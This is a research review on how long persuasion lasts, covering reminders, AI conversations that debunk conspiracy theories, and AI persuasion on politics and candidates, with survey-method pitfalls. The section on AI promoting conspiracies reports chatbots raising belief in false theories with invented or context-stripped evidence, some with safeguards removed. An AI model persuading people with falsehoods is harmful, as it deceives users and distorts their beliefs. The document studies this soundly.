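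### What reminders show about forgetting

If persuasion fades because people forget the message, helping them remember it should slow the fading. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested this in five experiments with 11,759 people, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Written and video warnings against misinformation could remain effective for a month, while the effects of games designed to teach the same skills appeared to fade faster. Booster messages designed to strengthen memory of the original lesson helped restore the fading effects. The researchers propose that both memory and motivation to resist misinformation affect how long the protection lasts.

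Chae and colleagues found that reminders also helped the effects of fact-checks last. Their second experiment varied both the fact-check and the delay before the follow-up, and people who received simple "accuracy reminders" kept more of the effect. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from Song's research group, describes the reminders as prompts to think about accuracy or return to the facts. It suggests that the correction was no longer "top of mind", though people had not necessarily forgotten it.

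These results show that at least some of the fading is reversible. They also count against the idea that the effect fades mainly because people reconsider the message and reject it, since a reminder of a rejected message should do little. But they don't show that forgetting caused the fading, because a reminder can work in several ways.

Suppose a leaflet saying that the tram would shorten journeys persuades a resident to support it, but a month later she no longer does. A postcard repeating the claim wins her over again. She may have forgotten the claim and learned it a second time. She may have remembered it but not thought of it when a pollster asked for her opinion. Or she may have thought of it but found an opponent's argument about cost more convincing until the postcard repeated the claim.

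The postcard might have persuaded her even if she had never seen the leaflet. An experimenter can test this by sending some households only the leaflet, some only the postcard, some both and some neither. The table shows two possible results, measured as the increase in support over households that received neither.

| What households received | Postcard only adds its own effect | Postcard also revives the leaflet's effect |
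|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 1 | 1 |
| Postcard | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 8 |

A researcher who compared only the leaflet group with the group that got both would see a rise whether the postcard acted only as a new message or had a stronger effect on households that had read the leaflet. A stronger effect on those households would suggest that some effect of the leaflet had remained.

The content of the reminder matters too. A postcard that repeats the claim could help somebody who has forgotten it completely, but a note that only mentions "the leaflet you read last month" can help only if the reader still remembers some of what the leaflet said. A general prompt to think about accuracy also contains no facts about the claim, but it could make even people who never saw a fact-check answer more carefully, so experimenters need to test it on some people who haven't seen one as well.

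Asking people what they remember before reminding them would help separate forgetting from the other explanations. If they can recall the message but their opinion has returned to where it was, forgetting the message is not the cause. The results for television advertisements on policy issues suggest that forgetting is not the explanation, as does the finding that many of Hovland and Weiss's students could still name a distrusted source.

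Follow-up surveys can act as reminders. Voters in the doorstep experiments answered up to four surveys, and readers in the opinion-piece experiment answered three. Each survey gave people who had received the message another chance to think about it, while the comparison group had no message to recall. The effects may therefore have lasted longer than they would in ordinary life. The dozens of unrelated questions in the doorstep surveys reduced this risk but could not remove it. Surveying some people only at the final date would show how much the earlier surveys had helped preserve the effect.

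## AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, 2024 to 2026

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported that an eight-minute conversation with an AI system lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about a fifth, and they detected no fading two months later. Most fact-checks, by contrast, lose their effect within weeks. The result also went against the view of many psychologists that people believe such theories to meet a need, such as for control or for feeling unique, and that evidence would therefore hardly matter.

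### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

In the first of their two studies, in January 2024, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence. Participants then rated how confident they were that the sentence was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only the 774 people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or above and agreed that the summary was accurate.

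About 60% of participants were randomly assigned to a conversation in which the model tried to talk them out of the theory. The model had their reasons and their rating from the start, and they exchanged three rounds of messages with it. The comparison group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether dogs make better pets than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI system, and rated the same sentence again afterwards.

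Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In Study 2, with new participants and slightly different questions, the difference was 12.3 points.

The reduction of about 20% is relative to the initial rating, so a person who began at 80 would typically have ended near 63. Most participants therefore still leaned towards their theory. In Study 1, 27% of those who discussed their theory dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

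### Who answered two months later

Only Study 1, the smaller of the two studies, had follow-ups, so all the evidence of persistence comes from it. 631 people rated their theory again after 10 days, and 529 did after two months. Belief changed by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31).

If the comparison group also stayed level, at least 86% of the initial effect remained, which would mean a half-life of more than nine months under exponential decay. Most effects in earlier research faded much faster, as did those of the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up. Ethan Porter, a political scientist who was not involved, said in Science's *AI chatbot shows promise in talking people out of conspiracy theories* (2024) that the method "worked so well for so long".

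The debunking conversations in Study 1 also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that were not discussed. Participants rated 15 well-known theories, and the researchers excluded any that matched the one discussed. Among the remaining theories that each person had believed at the start, ratings fell by 9.4 points after a debunking conversation and by 3.3 points in the comparison group. The effect of the conversation was therefore 6.1 points, and two months later it was 5.3 points, or 88% of its original size.

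About a third of each group did not answer the two-month survey. Costello and colleagues found that, among people who had a debunking conversation, those who answered and those who did not had started with about the same level of belief. But those who did not answer could still have been the people the model had persuaded least, or people who had since returned to their earlier belief.

The researchers also recalculated the effect assuming that the 14% of participants who had not completed the follow-up went back to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. More than 14% missed the two-month survey. If all of them had gone back to their original belief and everyone else had kept the full effect, the average would be about 11.5 points. Even then, two thirds of the effect would have remained, far more than for most fact-checks.

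Participants rated exactly the same sentence four times, so someone who remembered giving it a 60 might have repeated that number for consistency. This problem can arise in any survey that repeats a question, and it is harder to rule out.

### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study, which it had published. Such a notice warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. Meagan Phelan's news release, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, gives two causes. The researchers had not applied the screening criteria in their analysis as the article described, and the public dataset contained extra rows that an error in merging code had spliced together. The researchers told *Science* that a corrected analysis gave results that matched the originals in direction, statistical significance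 and substantive size.

The accepted manuscript shows signs of the trouble in its participant counts. The abstract gives a total of 2,190 conspiracy believers, but the samples listed for the two studies, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327. The manuscript also reports that about 15.7% of people dropped out before the 10-day survey. That rate fits 631 people returning out of 748, but if 774 had started, it would be 18.5%. The two-month dropout rate does fit a starting sample of 774. The researchers seem to have used different totals in different places.

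On 29 September 2026, the researchers posted corrected data in the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The archive has 748 screened records for Study 1 and 1,346 for Study 2. The primary analyses use answers from the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation.

| | Accepted manuscript | Corrected data | Net change |
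|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 774 | 748 | −3% |
| Study 2 | 1,553 | 1,346 | −13% |

The archive's revised abstract still says that belief fell by about 20% and that the fall remained two months later, but the archive's description gives no new estimate of how much remained. According to that description, the correction keeps "the original follow-up restrictions" for persistence, but it does not list them. The change of 0.03 points over two months and the lower limit of 86% therefore come from the uncorrected analysis, and the exact values may shift.

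A large revision would be surprising. Study 1 lost few records, and the screening used answers that people gave before the conversation. Loose screening can let in people who do not believe a conspiracy theory, which would change the size of the average effect, but participants were still randomly assigned to discuss the theory with the model. Spliced rows could be worse, because they could pair one person's earlier answer with another person's later one. But such mixing would usually obscure a difference between the groups, and the difference here was large.

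The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). He did not mention how long the effects lasted. The immediate effect is therefore well supported, but the two-month result still depends on 529 people in one study.

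### Theories about events only days old

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could reduce belief in theories so new that hardly any rebuttals had been published. For older theories, such as those about the Moon landing or the attacks of 11 September 2001, a model can draw on decades of rebuttals. One experiment took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and another 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses cover 472 people who suspected a conspiracy in the Trump shooting and 1,042 who suspected one in the Kirk killing.

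Half of the participants had a conversation of at least five rounds with one of Google's Gemini models, which tried to change their minds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter chatted with the model about cats and dogs. The conversations averaged about seven minutes.

The debunking conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment compared with the chat about pets, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list of facts. The list alone therefore lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the chat about pets did. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with 3 in the pet conversation and none who read the list. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unpersuaded, so their leaving did not inflate the effect.

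These effects are about half the size of those in 2024, which is still large given how little information the model had about the subject. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, its output included emphatic false claims that Kirk had not been murdered.

Neither experiment can show whether the effect lasted, because the researchers' later surveys were about other events, not the original theory. Two months after the Trump rally, another gunman hid on Trump's property, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about that. About a month after the conversations in the Kirk experiment, they asked 872 people about an attack on a church in Michigan. The table compares people who had the debunking conversation with everyone else.

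| Later question | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt on Trump: only a powerful few will know the truth | Odds 0.52 times as high | 0.31 to 0.84 |
| Second attempt on Trump: the truth will be hidden from most people | Odds 0.48 times as high | 0.29 to 0.78 |
| Church attack: belief in a conspiracy | 0.5 points lower | 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher |
| Other popular conspiracy theories, asked after the Kirk experiment | 3.3 points lower | 6.6 to 0.1 lower |

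The abstract of an earlier version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* overstated the Trump results by describing treated people as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the second attempt. Their odds of believing were 0.52 times those of the comparison group, which is not the same as being half as likely. If half of the comparison group held a belief, 34% of the treated group would hold it, making them about a third less likely to do so. The researchers also had not preregistered the Trump analysis, and 270 people is a small sample for such a comparison.

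The researchers did register the Kirk follow-up, and they found no effect on beliefs about the church attack. The effect on other popular theories only just reached significance, and it shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after they adjusted for who had come back. The adjustment matters because there was some evidence that whether people returned depended on which conversation they had and how much they believed afterwards.

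Costello and colleagues also used a more sensitive analysis of the Kirk data to test whether, among people with the same initial belief, those whose belief fell further during the experiment were less inclined to see a conspiracy in the church attack a month later. On average, 12% of the immediate change showed up in beliefs about the attack and 19% in beliefs about other popular theories. Someone whose belief in a Kirk conspiracy fell 10 points more than a similar person's would score about 1.2 points lower on belief in a conspiracy behind the church attack.

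This is a correlation, because the experiment did not randomly assign how much people changed their minds. People who are easily reassured might lower their rating after any conversation and also be less likely to see a plot in the next event. But the estimate is compatible with the finding of no overall effect. If 12% of a 7.5-point fall carries over, the conversation would change beliefs about the church attack by 0.9 points, which the experiment was too imprecise to detect. The same analysis found no sign of a sleeper effect, which here means an influence on later beliefs that did not come through the immediate change.

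*Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, a New Atlas article on the journal version of the research, says the evidence on future conspiratorial thinking remains open to debate, which seems right. A lasting change in one belief also need not carry over to new events. A person could stay convinced for years that no one had staged the rally shooting and still suspect a plot behind the next one.

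Researchers have also applied the method to other topics. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues used conversations tailored to each person's beliefs to reduce election denial (*Dialogues on Democracy*). *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists a paper by their team on climate scepticism. Study 1 from 2024 is still the main evidence on how long people stay persuaded.

### Whether specific facts explain the effect

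Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that earlier attempts at debunking had failed because they were too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address neither reason. An AI system can respond to the evidence each person finds convincing.

Suppose one resident opposes the tram because she thinks the tracks would block the fire station, and her neighbour because he has heard that a similar line went bankrupt. A leaflet about journey times addresses neither objection. If somebody shows her a map showing that the tracks run nowhere near the fire station, she loses her reason for opposing the tram. A month later she may have forgotten the map, but her objection will return only if she also forgets that it was wrong.

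That would explain why the effect lasted, and the researchers connect it to Petty and Cacioppo's central route, in which people who think arguments through keep their new opinions for longer. But the explanation depends on two claims, that specific evidence changes people's minds and that a change produced this way fades slowly. Nearly all of the research on mechanism concerns the first.

In the best-targeted experiment, *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4. The effect still appeared in most versions. In their paper on unfolding events, Costello and colleagues cite this work as showing that the effect depends mainly on relevant facts and evidence.

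The effect does not seem to depend on trust in a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked to a model that the researchers presented as either an AI tool or a human expert, sometimes giving it a more human tone. Belief fell by about the same amount either way. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the model's focus on evidence. This is weaker support, because people are often wrong about what changed their minds, and crediting the evidence makes them look reasonable.

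The comparison with the list of facts also suggests that tailoring makes persuasion more effective. The list moved beliefs about the two shootings by about 1 point, and the conversation moved them by about 7. But the conversation was also interactive, and people were asked to defend their views, so any of these differences could have contributed to the larger effect.

The Trump experiment fits the explanation least well. Investigators had released almost nothing about the gunman's motives, so the model had few facts to offer. It used less logic and evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, recommended reliable sources and asked questions that made people reflect. Belief still fell by 7 points. Facts may therefore be the most persuasive element without being necessary. Beliefs only a week old may also be easier to shift, as the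 researchers suggest. They did not vary the model's strategies at random, so the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

All of these findings are about belief straight after a conversation, so they don't explain why the effect in Study 1 lasted when the effects of fact-checks, which also consist of facts, mostly did not. Perhaps it lasted because participants reached a conclusion about their theory, entered it as a new rating and remembered it, as in online judgement. Rating a belief can't be enough by itself, because people in the fact-check experiments also rated their beliefs straight away, and those beliefs still drifted back.

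Another possibility is that people put more effort into the conversation. They chose the theory, wrote out their reasons and argued about them for eight minutes, while fact-check experiments usually choose the claim for participants. It might also matter that few people hear arguments for a decades-old theory every day, whereas they keep hearing a false claim from a current election campaign.

An experiment could directly test whether answering people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory makes the change in belief last. Some people would have a conversation that answers their reasons, and others would have an equally long one with accurate facts that do not address them. Both groups would rate their belief in their theory immediately afterwards and two months later. If it does, the first group should keep a larger share of its initial drop in belief.

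### When the AI system argues for the theory

The same kind of conversation can also spread a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans in four experiments to name a theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued for or against it. Almost all the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

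| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except where the researchers had told the model to be accurate, arguing for a false theory raised belief in it about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. The researchers had no comparison group, but in earlier studies people who chatted about something else hardly changed their beliefs. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

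The result changes the explanation that "specific facts" persuade people, because those facts need not be true. In the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, 23% of the checkable claims the model made for a theory were false, yet participants rated its arguments as stronger than those of the model that argued against. People responded to what looked like evidence, which they could not check during the conversation.

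Telling GPT-4o to be accurate when arguing for a conspiracy theory cut its effect on belief by about two thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. But the model could still raise belief by choosing true statements and leaving out their context. Such a conversation is hard to correct afterwards because none of its sentences are false.

None of this shows whether false beliefs last as long as corrections, because the researchers, for ethical reasons, corrected misled participants before the session ended. They told participants about the deception, and the model rebutted each false claim it had made. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, belief then fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant was 49% sure at the start that the government controls behaviour with chemicals from aircraft, 99% sure after the model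 argued for it with invented evidence, and 10% sure after the correction.

The correction shows that people can give up a new false belief within minutes if somebody refutes it in detail. It provides little evidence about what would happen to someone who never heard a correction, which is the case that matters for deliberate manipulation. The reported results also do not extend beyond the session, so it is unknown whether the correction lasted.

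Research on the sleeper effect gives a reason to check whether such corrections last. A correction that follows a persuasive message resembles the editor's note in Gruder's experiments, and belief rose in the weeks after that note. If people forgot the rebuttal sooner than the vivid invented evidence, some of the false belief could return. But the note only said that the article's conclusion was wrong, while the model answered the claims one by one, and Study 1 suggests that the effect of such answers can last for two months.

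There are also arguments for and against expecting false beliefs to last if nobody corrects them. If opinions last because people have thought through the arguments for them, beliefs based on false arguments should last too, since people thought about those arguments just as willingly. But someone who adopts a false theory is likely to meet contrary evidence later, at least if their friends and favourite news sources reject the theory, while someone who has given one up is more likely to meet evidence that confirms their new view.

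How long persuasion lasts may also depend on how the immediate change is distributed across people. With the safeguards removed, GPT-4o moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when arguing against a theory and 7% when arguing for it, although the average changes were similar. Corrections would last longer than persuasion towards a theory if people who abandon a theory seldom return to it, while those who become more open to one soon return to their earlier view. Costello and colleagues did not test this.

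Researchers could answer part of the question without leaving anyone misled. They could survey the corrected participants a month later, alongside people who had only had a neutral chat, and see whether belief in the theory had risen again. To measure how long an uncorrected false belief lasts, they could use a harmless claim, such as an invented story about how a long-dead architect chose the colour of a bridge, and delay the correction until the final survey. Half of the participants would instead start out believing a similar false story and have a conversation that corrected it. Because the stories would be similar, any difference in how fast the two effects faded would be easier to attribute to whether what the AI system had told people was true.

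## AI dialogues about political issues and candidates, 2025 to 2026

Political arguments made by AI systems seem to lose their effect on opinion faster than the debunking conversations did. In two large projects published in December 2025, between a third and two fifths of the immediate change remained after about a month. In another project, about a seventh remained five to ten months after people talked to an AI system.

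### One month after a conversation about policy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss a political issue with an AI system instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants answered three questions about the position, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Across three studies, the researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues. They report 42,357 separate participants; the abstract's total of 76,977 counts people once for each study they joined.

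Only Study 1 had a follow-up, and its estimates of persistence cover only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study had two rounds of conversations. The first covered ten issues in areas such as health, immigration and tax, and the second covered several hundred. In the first round, some people read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o instead of talking to it, and they were also followed up. The table gives the effects in points, with 95% confidence intervals, compared with people who encountered no political argument.

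| What people received | Immediately | One month later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten issues | 8.8 (8.0 to 9.6) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| Conversation, several hundred issues | 9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| 200-word message, ten issues | 6.1 (5.0 to 7.2) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

The conversation persuaded people by 2.9 points more than the fixed message did on the same day, but by only about 0.1 points more a month later. The two effects may still have faded at the same rate, so this result doesn't establish that the effect of text lasts longer than that of conversation. If both had kept 40% of their effect, the advantage would have fallen to 1.2 points, a loss of about 1.8. That is within the confidence interval for the estimated loss, which is 2.8 points with an interval from 0.5 to 5.2.

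The result still matters for a manipulation guarantee because the size of the effect depends on the reference condition. After a month, GPT-4o's conversations still had an effect of more than 3 points compared with a neutral chat, but almost none compared with a short one-sided text.

The supplement's regression tables imply that about 7,000 people from the first round and 19,000 from the second answered both surveys. About a third of the 29,048 people who began the second round therefore did not answer the later survey. Fewer than 2% had dropped out before the survey right after the conversation.

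### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and the conversations changed their preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do. Another experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

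According to a summary of the article, the conversations lasted only three to five rounds, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. That is close to the 36% and 42% that remained for policy issues, and the figures are too imprecise to show that effects on opinions of candidates fade faster than effects on opinions of policies.

A third of the effect remaining after a month is a lot by the standards of television campaigns, since the advertisements in Texas lost nearly all their effect within about a week. If a similar share remains outside an experiment, a conversation in early October could still influence a vote in early November. But study participants have agreed to pay attention, unlike most television viewers. The experiments also measured preferences and voting intentions rather than votes.

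### Five to ten months later

The September 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 of the AI systems' original 12.9 points remained. It reached about 69% of the people who had discussed policies with AI systems or human persuaders. The median time since the conversation was ten months in the first two studies and five months in the third. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

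The AI systems remained 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.4. Their effect did not fade faster than that of the human debaters and canvassers, although Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect it would. The AI systems replied almost instantly with about 300 words at a time, while the humans wrote much shorter messages and took longer over them. The speed and length of the AI replies may have left people little chance to think of counterarguments, and research on persuasion suggests that opinions formed with less scrutiny fade sooner.

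The same project's fourth study measured real behaviour. People talked to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional fundraiser or, in the comparison group, to an AI system about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

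About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The difference between them had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of Claude's advantage had lasted. The comparison group had only 341 people even at the start, so the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect of either persuader. The second donation was also a new decision, and someone who still thought well of the charity may have felt that she had already done her share.

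None of these studies tested what happens when an AI system argues repeatedly for the same position. Participants in the 2026 policy studies could have several conversations, but within a study each was about a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, and they say this question matters more now that they know how much the effect of a single conversation fades.

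Several of the more worrying results come only from surveys taken straight after a conversation. In 2025, these include all the results of Studies 2 and 3, which tested larger models and models trained specifically to persuade. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate. In 2026, 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it straight after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

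### How a follow-up survey can mislead

Follow-up surveys that lose a third of their participants can make persuasion look more durable than it is. Suppose 100 residents read a letter in favour of a tram. It moves half of them by 20 points and the rest not at all, so its average effect is 10 points. A month later, half of the persuaded residents have returned to their old view, so the true effect is now 5 points, or 50% of the original. If the residents who still like the tram are the most willing to answer the follow-up, it will overstate the remaining effect.

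| Residents | Number | Effect at first | Effect a month later | Number who answer again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still persuaded | 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Persuaded, then went back | 25 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Never persuaded | 50 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Among the 50 residents who answer again, the average effect is 10 points. A researcher who compares this with the original average of 10 points for all 100 residents will conclude that the effect has not faded.

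The researchers in 2025 and 2026 calculated both effects among the people who came back, but this only partly solves the problem. In the example, the letter had at first moved these 50 residents by 14 points, so the share remaining is 10 / 14, or 71%. This is closer to the true share than 100%, but it is still too high because residents who had stayed persuaded were more likely to come back.

Equal return rates don't solve the problem. If 50 of 100 residents who never got the letter also answered again, the two rates would match, but the estimate would still be 71%. So the similar return rates that Hackenburg and colleagues report for AI and human conversations are only partly reassuring.

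A researcher can calculate how much the people who did not come back could change the result. In the second round of conversations in 2025, 42% of the effect remained among those who came back, but about a third did not. Suppose the conversation had at first moved the missing third as much as everyone else. The overall share remaining would then be about 27% if they had since lost all of the effect, and about 62% if they had lost none of it. Both cases are extreme, but the published confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty.

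**Answers given to please the researcher.** Some people say a conversation changed their minds only because they think the researcher wants to hear it. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI system would try to persuade them. Politeness probably inflates the first survey most, because the conversation has just ended. When the politeness wears off, the persuasion itself seems to have faded. Suppose 3 of an initial 9 points are politeness, which has gone a month later, when 3.8 points remain. The share remaining appears to be 42%, but 63% of the real 6-point change has lasted.

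Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please can hardly explain effects that persist for months. That's a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained in 2026, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may never have been persuasion. The donations are harder to explain as politeness because people gave up real money, although they might give up a few pence just to please someone.

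**Answers given to stay consistent.** The wish to appear consistent, already a concern in the debunking study, has the opposite effect. An old answer is easier to repeat when the survey reuses one sentence, as that study did, than when it asks three questions about an issue. Researchers can reduce the problem by changing the wording or by hiding the connection between the surveys as in the doorstep experiments.

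Even a single follow-up survey can remind people of the message just before they answer, and earlier surveys can do the same for later ones. People in the debunking study answered a survey after 10 days, which may have helped preserve the effect measured at two months. The 2025 political study had one follow-up, after a month, with no survey in between.

The share of the effect that remains is uncertain because it is one estimate divided by another. In the first round of conversations in 2025, the immediate effect was 8.8 points (standard error 0.39) and the later effect was 3.2 points (standard error 0.52). If the two errors are independent, the share remaining, 36%, could be anywhere from about 24% to 48%. Fewer people read the fixed message, so its share of 50% could be anywhere from 23% to 76%.

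The same problem affects the 2026 comparison between AI systems and humans, in which 14% of the AI systems' effect and 5% of the humans' effect remained. Dividing the limits of each later confidence interval by the immediate effect gives roughly 3% to 26% for the AI systems and −15% to 26% for the humans. The data do not show that the AI systems kept a larger share of their effect. Their remaining effect was clearly larger in points, but so was their immediate effect.

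### Why political persuasion fades more than debunking

These pitfalls are unlikely to explain the whole difference between political conversations and debunking. About 40% of the political effect remained after one month, while the original analysis of the debunking study implied that at least 86% of its effect remained after two months. Even under the worst assumption about the people missing from the debunking follow-up, two thirds of the effect would have remained. The political effect would come close to that level only if everyone missing from the political follow-up had kept the full effect.

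One possible reason is that the debunking conversations targeted belief in a factual claim, while the political ones targeted support for a policy or candidate. Support depends on more than one fact. A resident may learn that the tram would shorten her journey, remember this for months and still go back to opposing the tram because of its cost or her party's opposition. In the experiment on the Affordable Care Act, the improvement in people's factual beliefs lasted longer than the change in their opinion of the law.

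The type of argument is a less likely explanation, because political conversations also worked best when they were full of information. In the 2025 study, models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. If similar arguments produce a lasting change in one case and not in the other, the difference may lie in what the researchers measured. Targeting a factual claim may help persuasion last, but it isn't enough, because fact-checks do this too and most of them lose their effect within weeks.

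Personal relevance could also matter. People in the debunking study chose a theory they believed, while the researchers assigned the political issues at random. A participant with little interest in the assigned issue might agree with the model for ten minutes and never think about the issue again.

Two details of the 2025 political study count against this explanation, or at least some versions of it. Participants wrote down the reasons for their opinion before the conversation and explained any change afterwards. Both steps should have encouraged them to think the issue through and remember their conclusion, yet most of the effect still faded. The experiments on candidates also count against it, because many voters care a great deal about who becomes president, yet about two thirds of the effect had faded after about a month.

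Tailoring differs from relevance, since a model can adapt its arguments to somebody who doesn't care about the subject. Giving the political models information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. That figure covers only the immediate effect, so it doesn't show whether tailored arguments have longer-lasting effects.

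Later counter-messages are another plausible cause of the fading. A voter persuaded to favor a candidate in September will hear from the other side until election day, whereas believers in an old conspiracy theory seldom hear new arguments for it. If counter-messages were the main cause, persuasion should last much longer on issues that are seldom in the news. In the 2025 study, 36% of the effect remained for the set of ten issues and 42% for the set of several hundred, a difference well within the margin of error. This is only a rough test, because many of the several hundred issues were also in the news.

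The donation study gives another reason to doubt that counter-messages are the main cause. Save the Children faces no opposition comparable to a rival political party, yet the effect on donations was undetectable within five months. Forgetting, or the feeling of having already given, could explain that result.

The studies also differ in ways unrelated to politics. The 86% figure for debunking is correct only if belief in the comparison group stayed level for two months. The researchers had selected people who rated their theory at 50 or above, and people who score high on one day tend to score a little lower later. If a debunking conversation lowers belief from 80 to 63, and belief in the comparison group then drifts from 80 to 76, the effect falls from 17 points to 13, or 76% of its original size, even if belief among people who had the conversation stays at 63.

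The political study may have had the opposite problem. Its participants received a debrief after the first survey. If the debrief told them that the model had been trying to persuade them, it was a discounting cue after the message and could have removed part of the effect within minutes. In the follow-up a month later, that loss would look like fading. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by measuring opinions again right after the debrief.

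Of these explanations, the distinction between facts and attitudes has the best support, because the Affordable Care Act experiment measured both in the same people. The distinction also matters for testing AI systems, because testers who follow up by asking only whether people still support the tram could find no effect even if those people still believe something false that the system told them about it.

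## Bayesian models of belief and the permanence of updates

Under the simplest form of Bayes' rule, a message that changes someone's belief about a fixed fact adds a permanent shift to her log-odds. Yet most of the persuasive effects that researchers have tracked since 1949 shrank over time, and a few grew. Theorists have modified the model in two main ways to allow for this, by letting the fact change after the message or by letting the person forget some of what she has learned.

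### What is permanent and what is not

Take the claim that the tram would shorten journeys, and assume that it is either true or false for good. After n pieces of evidence, a resident's log-odds are:

log-odds = starting log-odds + ln LR₁ + ln LR₂ + … + ln LRₙ

Each LR is the likelihood ratio of one piece of evidence, given everything she had heard before it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Later evidence can outweigh a term but never removes it. For example, a message with a ratio of 4 takes her from 50% to 80%, and an equally strong report against the tram then brings her back to 50%. The message still has its full effect, because without it she would now be at 20%.

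The message's permanent effect is a gap of ln 4, about 1.39, between her log-odds and those of a similar person who missed the message but saw the same later evidence. This assumes that the message doesn't change how she interprets later evidence. If it also made her distrust the tram's opponents, the gap could widen.

The gap in percentage points can close even if nobody forgets anything. The table compares the resident with a neighbour who started at 50% and never received the message, after both have seen the same further evidence.

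| Later evidence seen by both | With the message | Without it | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.00% | 50.00% | 30.00 | 1.39 |
| 100 to 1 for the claim | 99.75% | 99.01% | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| 100 to 1 against it | 3.85% | 0.99% | 2.86 | 1.39 |
| 2 to 1 against it | 66.67% | 33.33% | 33.33 | 1.39 |

Strong evidence in either direction leaves the message with almost no effect. Weak contrary evidence slightly increases that effect in points, which a researcher could mistake for delayed persuasion.

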